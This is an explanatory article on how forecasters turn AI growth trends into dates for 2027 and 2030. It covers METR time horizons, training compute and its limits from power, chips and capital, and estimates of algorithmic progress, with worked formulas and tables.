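# Extrapolating AI capability trends to 2027 and 2030: the trends used and how far the dates depend on them

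## How a growth rate becomes a date

Extrapolating AI capability trends is a way to forecast when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. A forecaster starts with a quantity that researchers have measured for several years, such as the computing power used to train a model or the length of the tasks a model can do. The forecaster then assumes this quantity will keep growing in some regular way and calculates when it will reach a chosen level. Most forecasts of advanced AI for 2027 or 2030 rely at least partly on this procedure. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, which is the quickest way to see which inputs the dates depend on.

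### What the near-term forecasts predict

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, gives some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that they all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. SAR means AI that a company would prefer, on its own, to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before this update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest among them, had given only a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. The group changed its mind mainly because METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, had estimated that AI is already speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic.

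A less demanding milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Many forecasters expect later dates. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s for artificial general intelligence. The most recent large survey of AI researchers they cite, from 2023, gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. These figures date from early 2026 or before, so they don't reflect the many developments since.

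The 2027 and 2030 dates both depend heavily on a graph from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The paper introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and took as its target a horizon of one month of work, or 167 working hours. According to AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the trend from 2019 to 2025 reaches that target in 2030, while the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 reaches it in 2027. Both projections use the same graph and target, so the three-year difference comes entirely from which period's trend is extended.

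The AI Futures Project then ran a more elaborate version that used probability distributions from several forecasters instead of single numbers. The most likely year for "superhuman coders" was 2027, which gave the scenario its name. The medians were mostly later, at October 2027 for one forecaster, December 2028 for another, and January 2032 for the average of a third group. Readers who know only the title may mistake the most likely year in a lopsided distribution for the median.

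*AI 2027* depicted AI going from full coding automation to superintelligence within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measured progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, which by itself moves that transition to between late 2027 and mid-2029. A preliminary analysis in July 2026 raised the figure to about 75%. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses 2030 as the end point for its outlook on capabilities. A panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report.

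### The quantities that forecasters extrapolate

Time horizons are one of several measured quantities in use. The others need a sentence or two each.

- Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer.
- Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, through better methods or data. Training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year is called effective compute.
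- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single capability score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, a benchmark being a fixed set of test problems.
- Pretraining loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower is better.
- Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so that 2x means twice as fast.

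Forecasters have recently begun using company revenue too. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added uplift and revenue to their model in August because they had grown unhappy with relying on time horizons alone. Whichever quantity forecasters pick, they also need a target level, the value they equate with a milestone such as AC or SAR.

Most of these quantities have grown more or less exponentially, which means they multiply by roughly the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The time a quantity takes to double is its doubling time. Some papers give a yearly factor instead. Fourfold growth per year is two doublings, so the doubling time is six months, and tenfold growth per year is a doubling every 3.6 months.

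Exponential growth is hard to judge by eye on an ordinary chart, because the curve looks almost flat for years and then rises steeply. Forecasters therefore plot it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the distance from 1 minute to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, the growth is superexponential and the line bends upwards.

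On a logarithmic scale, an error that multiplies every measurement by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. Suppose METR's human testers took twice as long over every task as a company's own engineers would. Every time horizon, for old and new models alike, would then be double what it should be, and the whole line would sit one doubling too high on the chart.

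### The formula

If a quantity is at level L today and doubles every D months, it will be at L × 2^(t/D) after t months. It reaches a target level T when 2^(t/D) equals T/L.

The base-2 logarithm, written log2, counts doublings: log2 of 8 is 3, because 1 doubled three times makes 8. Taking it on both sides gives t/D = log2(T/L), and so

date = start + doubling time × log2(target level / current level)

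The logarithm in this expression is the number of doublings left. It multiplies the doubling time, so it also multiplies any error in the doubling time. If the true doubling time is one month longer than the forecaster thinks, a target four doublings away is reached four months later than forecast, and one ten doublings away ten months later.

The calculation takes the logarithm of the ratio between the target level and the current level, so errors in either level change the date much less than errors in the doubling time. If today's AI is twice as capable as the measurement suggests, one doubling has already happened, and the date comes forward by one doubling time. Doubling the target moves the date back by the same amount. However far off the target is, a tenfold error in either level moves the date by only about 3.3 doubling times.

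When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add up on a logarithmic scale. Effective compute, for example, is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If each of these doubles every six months, effective compute doubles every three months.

Doubling is not a useful measure for some quantities, so forecasters adapt the formula. A forecaster who fits a straight line to a score such as the ECI divides the gap to the target by the yearly gain in points. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate coding uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1x means no help. Going from 1.5x to 2x is then one doubling (0.5 to 1), and going from 2x to 3x is another (1 to 2).

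### A worked example

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026. METR (2026) put its 50% time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, rounded here to 12 hours. The first target, METR's work-month of 167 hours, is 13.9 times that starting level, or 3.8 doublings. The second, a work-year of 2,000 hours, is 167 times the starting level, or 7.4 doublings.

METR has published several doubling times, and three are used here. The long-run figure, from 2019 onwards, is seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a re-estimate with a larger set of tasks, gives 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. The shortest, 3.6 months, comes from the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

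| Doubling time | Growth per year | Work-month (167 hours, 3.8 doublings) | Work-year (2,000 hours, 7.4 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10x | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 4.3 months | 6.9x | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 7 months | 3.3x | April 2028 | May 2030 |

The table illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast. It assumes a constant growth rate from a single starting point, and the two targets represent only lengths in hours. The dates refer to public releases because METR plots its horizons against models' release dates.

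The slowest and fastest doubling times in the table differ by 3.4 months. That difference moves the date for the work-month by 13 months and the date for the work-year by 25. April 2028 is both the late date for the work-month and the early date for the work-year. Two forecasters could therefore both predict April 2028 while disagreeing by a factor of three about how fast AI is improving each year, and by a factor of twelve about the length of the tasks it will be able to do by then.

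Rounding the doubling time also shifts the date. METR's long-run figure is 196 days, or 6.4 months, but METR usually gives it as seven months. Using 196 days moves the projected date for reaching the work-year from May 2030 to January 2030.

The starting point is less certain than the figure of 11 hours 59 minutes suggests. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the test set contains few very long tasks and the model had solved most of them at least some of the time. At 4.3 months per doubling, the work-month would arrive in November 2027 if the true starting level is 5.3 hours, and in July 2026, which has already passed, if it is 66 hours.

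Choices in the analysis matter less than that, but they can still move the date by months. When METR left out tasks that are publicly available online, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, which delays the work-month by about three months at the same doubling time. Also correcting for noise in the estimates of how long tasks take humans lowered it to about 5 hours 20 minutes, for a total delay of about five months. METR considers the noise correction very uncertain.

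One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026) on the limits of the measure, considers the slope of the long-run trend and the date it leads to more important than any particular model's horizon. The formula supports this for distant targets, but for near ones the starting level can matter more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from the end of November, allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error of plausible size could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With 3.8 doublings left at 4.3 months each, a 10% error in the doubling time moves the date by about seven weeks, while a factor of 2.3 in the starting level moves it by five months. The two errors would have equal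 effects only with about twelve doublings to go.

Forecasters do sometimes have that many to go. In their April 2026 update Kokotajlo and colleagues changed two inputs of the AC forecast at once. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and cut the 80% time horizon that AC would require from three years to one. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes, so three work-years lay more than twelve doublings away. On a plain exponential, taking a month and a half off each of those doublings brings the date forward by about eighteen months. The cut in the target looks like the bolder revision, but dividing by three removes only 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. (Kokotajlo's published median moved by less than the sum of the two. The group's model is not a plain exponential, so the comparison is only a rough one.)

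### Three kinds of uncertainty

A date from the formula can be wrong because the fitted growth rate is inaccurate, because the rate does not last, or because the target does not mean what the forecaster thinks it means. Distinguishing these errors is useful because more measurements of the same kind greatly improve the estimate of the rate but help very little in establishing what the target means.

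The fitted rate has statistical error. For the 131-day doubling time, METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. In the worked example, that range puts the work-month between March and October 2027, and the work-year between April 2028 and May 2029. The choice of which years to fit makes a larger difference. METR's fit to models since 2024 has a doubling time of only 89 days, less than half the long-run trend's 196 days, and would put the work-month in January 2027 and the work-year in November 2027.

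The date also depends on the choice of tasks. For largely the same models, the previous task set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023, while the new one gives 131. Over 7.4 doublings, that difference amounts to eight months. METR believes the new set is better, but notes that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and that the two sets probably differ somewhat in difficulty.

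Cotra's predictions show how hard it is to choose between a long-run growth rate and a recent one. In January 2026, the best model on METR's tasks had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised the guess to 24 in case the recent acceleration was real. By early March, after METR had measured Opus 4.6, Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Reaching 100 hours by then from 12 in February requires a doubling time of about three and a half months, close to the fastest row of the table.

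A good fit to past data is weak evidence that a growth rate will last, because that depends on what causes the growth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fits the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). An S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, is harder to rule out. Its early part looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of its ceiling. METR sets such curves aside because it has seen no sign of slowing, which is reasonable for describing the data but gives a forecaster little information about 2029.

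The recent, faster rate may not last, and it may not hold for all kinds of tasks. When METR first noticed it in early 2025, it suggested that companies had begun training models to carry out long sequences of actions, and that easy gains from this might be a one-time boost. Epoch AI later found acceleration on three measures of capability, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in those fields, which makes it easy to train models by trial and reward. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that can't be checked this way.

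Some doublings of the time horizon may also be easier than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. METR's estimates run from 3.5 minutes for the GPT-4 of March 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet two years later, so some of the growth in that period was relatively easy. This is a weaker reason to expect a slowdown than it would be if one had followed. In the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew from one hour to twelve, doubling about every 3.2 months.

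If the growth rate changes along the way, the formula can be applied to each period separately. Suppose the doubling time is 4.3 months until the work-month arrives in June 2027. If it then rises to seven months, the work-year arrives in July 2029 instead of September 2028. If it instead falls to two months, perhaps because AI has begun to do much of the research, the work-year arrives in January 2028. The work-month arrives on the same date in both cases, which is why forecasters with very different views of the long run can make similar forecasts for the next twelve months. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. According to METR, changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which sets how quickly the doubling times shorten, can move the arrival of AC anywhere from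 2028 to 2050.

Defining the target is the least statistical of the three problems. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task is 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour is 69 years later, in 2116. Targets stated as time horizons can be uncertain too. One expert whom the AI Futures Project consulted gave an 80% confidence range of 16 to 4,000 hours for the horizon needed for a superhuman coder. That range covers eight doublings, or almost three years at 4.3 months per doubling.

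METR chose one month partly because new employees start to be worth their pay at around that point. But its tasks are self-contained, while most month-long jobs involve working with other people. METR also warns that its current task set cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and a work-month is about ten times that long.

Ramez Naam, a critic of these extrapolations, calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that at 80% success, the horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If a milestone depends on real work and the ratio stays constant, the formula puts it a little over five doublings later, or nearly two years at 4.3 months per doubling. Naam believes the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer.

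Cotra notes, however, that people usually split a year-long project into pieces that take a few weeks at most, and AI agents might do the same, with some of them managing the others. In the extreme case, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting up a large project well is itself a long task. To the extent that it does work, the 13 to 25 months between the work-month and the work-year in the table would shrink, even at the same growth rate.

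## Training compute: how fast it has grown and what could stop it by 2030

Training compute has one of the longest records of the quantities that forecasters extrapolate. Its inputs (chips, electricity and money) are also unusually easy to count, so forecasters can estimate whether the world could supply enough of them by 2030. However, most of the recent compute figures are outsiders' estimates, because the leading AI companies keep the compute of their training runs secret.

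### Estimating a run from outside

One method counts the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × utilisation × length of the run

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually deliver. It is well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. The other method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

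Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. The factor of six covers about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out the adjustment. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count.

Vladimir Nesov, who makes such estimates on the forum LessWrong, gave an example in the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.x models have about 450 billion active parameters and were trained on 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. The second formula then gives about 7×10^25 FLOP. Nesov also guesses that the hardware was equivalent to 25,000 H100s. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 now used as a common unit, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation,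 25,000 H100s would take twelve weeks to complete the run, which is plausible. But Nesov did not observe the model's size or the number of chips, and inferred the size partly from the profit margins Anthropic would earn by serving the model to customers.

FLOP counts can cause some confusion because an H100 does twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. A company that switches to 8-bit therefore gets a higher count from the same chips in the same time.

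### The growth rate and its parts

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. This growth doubles compute every 5.2 months and has multiplied that of the top five models by about 10,000.

The estimated growth rate depends on the models and years chosen, as it does for time horizons. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year across AI models since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database in December 2026, gets 4.3-fold for notable models. Training compute for language models grew fastest while they were catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. According to Epoch AI, it grew by as much as ninefold a year for notable language models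 as a group between June 2017 and May 2024, but growth for the largest of them slowed to about fivefold after they caught up in mid-2020. Fourfold a year fits better for frontier models of all kinds since 2018. The usual summary is therefore "four- to fivefold a year".

The latest records suggest slower growth. An earlier summary by Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. As of December 2026, the highest estimate was about 9.4×10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The record therefore rose 1.9-fold in fourteen months, whereas fivefold annual growth would have raised it 6.5-fold. Two estimates are weak evidence, and Grok 4 may have been ahead of the trend. The database also has no compute figure for about half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones.

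The fivefold annual growth in training compute reflects both higher spending and more computing per dollar. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year, while computing performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth of 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate. Performance per dollar barely improved between 2023 and mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

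Part of the spending pays for longer training runs, since using chips for longer costs more. Training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Dividing the 3.5-fold annual growth in spending by 1.4 shows that spending per month of training has grown 2.5-fold a year.

Of the sources of growth in training compute, longer training runs are the most likely to end soon. Chips and methods improve so quickly that a company planning a run beyond a certain length would do better to start later with newer ones. Epoch AI puts that length at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If run length then stayed constant and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, either by building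 clusters faster or by spreading one run over several sites.

### What four more years of growth would require

Small differences in the annual growth rate become large within a few years. Over four years, growth of fourfold a year multiplies compute by 256, and fivefold a year by 625. The table starts from the GPT-6 Astra estimate and projects the size of the largest training run in September 2030. Its last column gives the number of H100-equivalents needed to complete that run in nine months at 40% utilisation.

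| Growth per year | Increase in four years | Largest run, September 2030 | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 39x | 4×10^28 FLOP | 4 million |
| 3.6x | 168x | 1.6×10^29 FLOP | 17 million |
| 4x | 256x | 2.4×10^29 FLOP | 25 million |
| 5x | 625x | 5.9×10^29 FLOP | 62 million |
| 6x | 1,296x | 1.2×10^30 FLOP | 130 million |

To compare these rates with a projection stated as a multiple "by 2030", readers need to know the projection's base year. For example, a 125-fold increase by 2030 means growth of fivefold a year from 2027, 3.3-fold a year from 2026, or 2.6-fold a year from 2025.

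**Power.** The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has an estimated capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Under the table's assumptions, it could complete a run about fifteen times the size of GPT-6 Astra's in nine months, so power at a single site does not yet prevent larger runs. Epoch AI writes that today's largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million US homes. If 1.5 million H100-equivalents need roughly a gigawatt, the 62 million in the fivefold row would need about 40 gigawatts, minus any savings from more efficient chips by then.

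Data centres have been growing fast enough to make this conceivable. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued until September 2030, the largest site would have well over 100 million H100-equivalents. Known plans look slower. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, compared with about 6 million if the trend continued. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so within the next few months companies will have to start building most of the sites that will be running at the end of 2028. The sites for 2030 are still mostly intentions.

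**Chips.** The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The largest training runs can grow faster than this only by taking a rising share of the world's chips. There is still room for that, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used just 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. But if their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows 2.5-fold, their share rises 1.6-fold each year, going from a quarter of the total in 2025 to all of it in 2028. An Epoch AI newsletter argues, without this arithmetic, that once the top companies hold much more of the world's compute, their growth will depend more directly on how fast total production grows.

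If the compute used in the largest training run grew fivefold a year for two years and then 2.5-fold a year for the next two, it would be 156 times today's level in September 2030. That is a quarter of what four years of fivefold growth would give.

How soon a company reaches this ceiling depends on how much compute it already has, which outsiders know only roughly. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with OpenAI perhaps slightly ahead and Anthropic almost certainly well behind OpenAI.

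**Capital.** Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected AI investment for the year at nearly $700 billion, part of it for leases, power contracts and maintenance. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported $156.1 billion for the first quarter, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before, and over $1 trillion for 2027. An increase from $700 billion to $1 trillion is a little over 40%, while the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $1 billion in 2026 would be followed by one costing $150 billion in 2030.

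A run at that price is possible in an industry that invests more than a trillion dollars a year, but it would take a large share of one company's budget. Faster growth in total investment would also be difficult. Epoch AI argues in its newsletter that speeding up chip production from this level of investment "would require dramatic economic changes". On its dashboard, however, it says the trends in compute, cost and power appear set to continue through 2030. The investment figures fit the newsletter's view better, at least for the last two years of the decade.

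Bengio and colleagues name data, along with energy, as a bottleneck that could slow AI progress before 2030. This limit is the hardest to quantify. For a given amount of compute, a model performs best when its parameters and training text grow in roughly equal proportion, so the text needed grows with the square root of compute. Four years of fivefold annual growth would multiply compute by 625 and the text needed by about 25. If Nesov is right that Opus 4.x was trained on 27 trillion tokens, a successor at that scale would need around 675 trillion.

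Companies can work around a shortage of training text by repeating data, having models write new text, or putting more of their compute into later stages of training, in which models learn by attempting tasks. These methods also use compute, so a shortage might change what companies do with their chips more than how many they use. Growth in FLOP alone doesn't show whether each operation would then improve a model as much as before.

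### When the estimates are too high

Outsiders rarely get to check their estimates of training compute against a developer's own figures. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

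The word "most" matters. Nesov reads it as consistent with more than 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. For the Opus 4.x models, though, Nesov had previously guessed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each, which comes to 3×10^26 FLOP. The new guess is a quarter of that. Nesov also lowered the forecast for a larger run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027, from 6×10^27 FLOP to 1.5×10^27. (Part of both revisions is a switch from 8-bit to 16-bit operations, so the compute in H100s fell by less. For Opus 4.x it halved.)

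The effect of a fourfold error on a trend line depends on which estimates contain it. If every estimate is four times too high, the growth rate is still right, but the line runs two doublings, or about ten months, ahead of the truth. But companies used to publish the size of their models and training data, so estimates for 2020 are probably much better than those for 2026. If the early figures are correct and only the latest are four times too high, an estimated fivefold annual growth over six years was really just under fourfold. That error is as large as the difference between the two usual growth rates. Extending the line to 2030 carries it forward, and the table shows the resulting gap, with 256 at fourfold growth and 625 at fivefold.

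Kaplan's statement does not show that the real trend has been overstated by this much. Epoch AI fits its trend to the models with the most compute, and the seven highest estimates in its database are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic may also be unusual. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports McCandlish saying that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. Still, outsiders estimate the other companies' training compute with the same methods that failed for Claude, and those companies have published no comparable correction.

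Estimates of training compute can also be too low. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers now also spend significant compute on generating synthetic data, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and teaching models to reason. The usual ways of counting often leave this out, so two honest estimates for the same model can differ because they include different activities.

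Kaplan also disclosed that some models advanced the frontier with less than about a ninth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster who inferred the state of AI from the largest known training run would have missed them. McCandlish similarly concluded that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than outsiders expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. Both say compute remains essential to AI research.

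### Compute outside the training run

A company can need a huge amount of compute even if its individual training runs are modest. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

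A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Even at an assumed $5 per hour, that would cost $350 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic now spends in a year. The company could have trained a model with ten times the compute by moving a modest part of its budget. Power, chips and capital limit how large a run could be, but a company's actual runs can stay well below that limit for years if it has better uses for the chips.

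Research is one such use, since researchers test many ideas on smaller models before a major run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling research compute with the same labour would speed up progress by 37%. A trend line for training compute would not show this speed-up, because no final run would have become larger. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate their compute, and gives a snapshot of its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

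The other large use is inference, which means running finished models, mostly for customers. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the number of tokens the world could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Better chips and software help narrow the gap. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for computing capacity. Inference brings in the revenue that pays for new data centres, but as long as demand exceeds supply, setting chips aside for a larger training run means serving fewer paying customers.

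## Algorithmic progress: the least certain of the growth rates

By the usual estimates, algorithmic progress has cut the compute needed for a given capability about as fast as training compute has grown, so it accounts for roughly half the growth in effective compute. It is much harder to measure than training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a policy paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, reports published estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

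### How researchers measure it

The basic method is to fix a level of performance and track the least training compute any model needs to reach it. If that minimum fell from 10^24 FLOP in 2022 to 10^23 in 2024, efficiency rose tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

Anson Ho, in a 2026 review for Epoch AI's newsletter, calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It requires each model's training compute, release date and capability score. Companies often keep the compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so few models from different years have comparable scores. Each line is therefore fitted to only a handful of models, and a single pair can produce an absurd slope. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. That implies a fivefold gain in training efficiency in a month, which would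 compound to 244-million-fold in a year.

Researchers can instead fit a statistical model to all the data at once, with capability depending on both compute and date. This uses data from many more AI models. However, compute grew and algorithms improved steadily over the same years, so it is hard to separate their effects on capability.

Both methods count better training data as algorithmic progress. They can also overstate compute savings when developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger BERT's capabilities with 3% of BERT's training compute. The usual count excludes the compute used to train BERT, so it shows a gain of more than thirtyfold.

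### The estimates so far

In an early estimate published in 2020, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The compute needed therefore halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7-fold a year. Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that compute requirements for image classifiers halved faster, every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

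The standard estimate for language models comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere, who fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Forecasters usually round this to a threefold efficiency gain per year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, still gives the study's range of two- to sixfold per year. A later calculation with updated data kept the same central estimate but widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

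Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at sixfold. They first combined many benchmarks into one capability score, and then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family used a single training recipe at four sizes, so compute was the main thing that varied. The average k was 0.168. The estimated b for the leading models rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

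The result is very sensitive to k. Llama 2's k of 0.20 gives a rate of fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives twentyfold. The researchers were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it. They also estimated k from all models at once, which gave 2.7- or 3.5-fold, depending on which models they counted as the frontier. This method probably gives too low a rate, because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, and the calculation attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute. An ordinary regression gave twentyfold. Estimates from lines on a graph ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. The central estimates from this one collection of benchmark results therefore differ by a factor of seven.

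Two other studies from 2025 differ by about as much. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used a statistical model and estimated threefold progress a year, while Aaron Scher drew lines on a graph and got a median of sixteenfold a year.

Ho reviewed these results in 2026 and gave a best guess of tenfold a year. This is higher than most of the formal estimates, partly because it covers all training, while they capture little of the progress in post-training, the later stages in which models learn to reason and carry out tasks. Ho and Berg had earlier estimated that the first reasoning models improved on some benchmarks by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have achieved.

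| Estimate | Systems | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown 2020 | Image classifiers | 1.7x | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu 2022 | Image classifiers | 2.5x | 1.4x to 8x (95%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues 2024 | Language models | about 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x (95%); 1.5x to 64x with updated data |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker 2025 | Language models | 3x | 2x to 40x (95%) |
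| Scher 2025 | Language models | 16x | 2x to 200x (80%, around a best guess of 20x) |
| Ho and colleagues 2025 | Language models | 6x | 1x to 50x (across model families) |
| Ho 2026 | Language models, all training | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still believes that the true rate is several-fold a year. Different methods and individual cases also give several-fold rates. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a two- to fivefold improvement a year. The cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science benchmark has fallen at a similar rate, 3.2-fold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.75.

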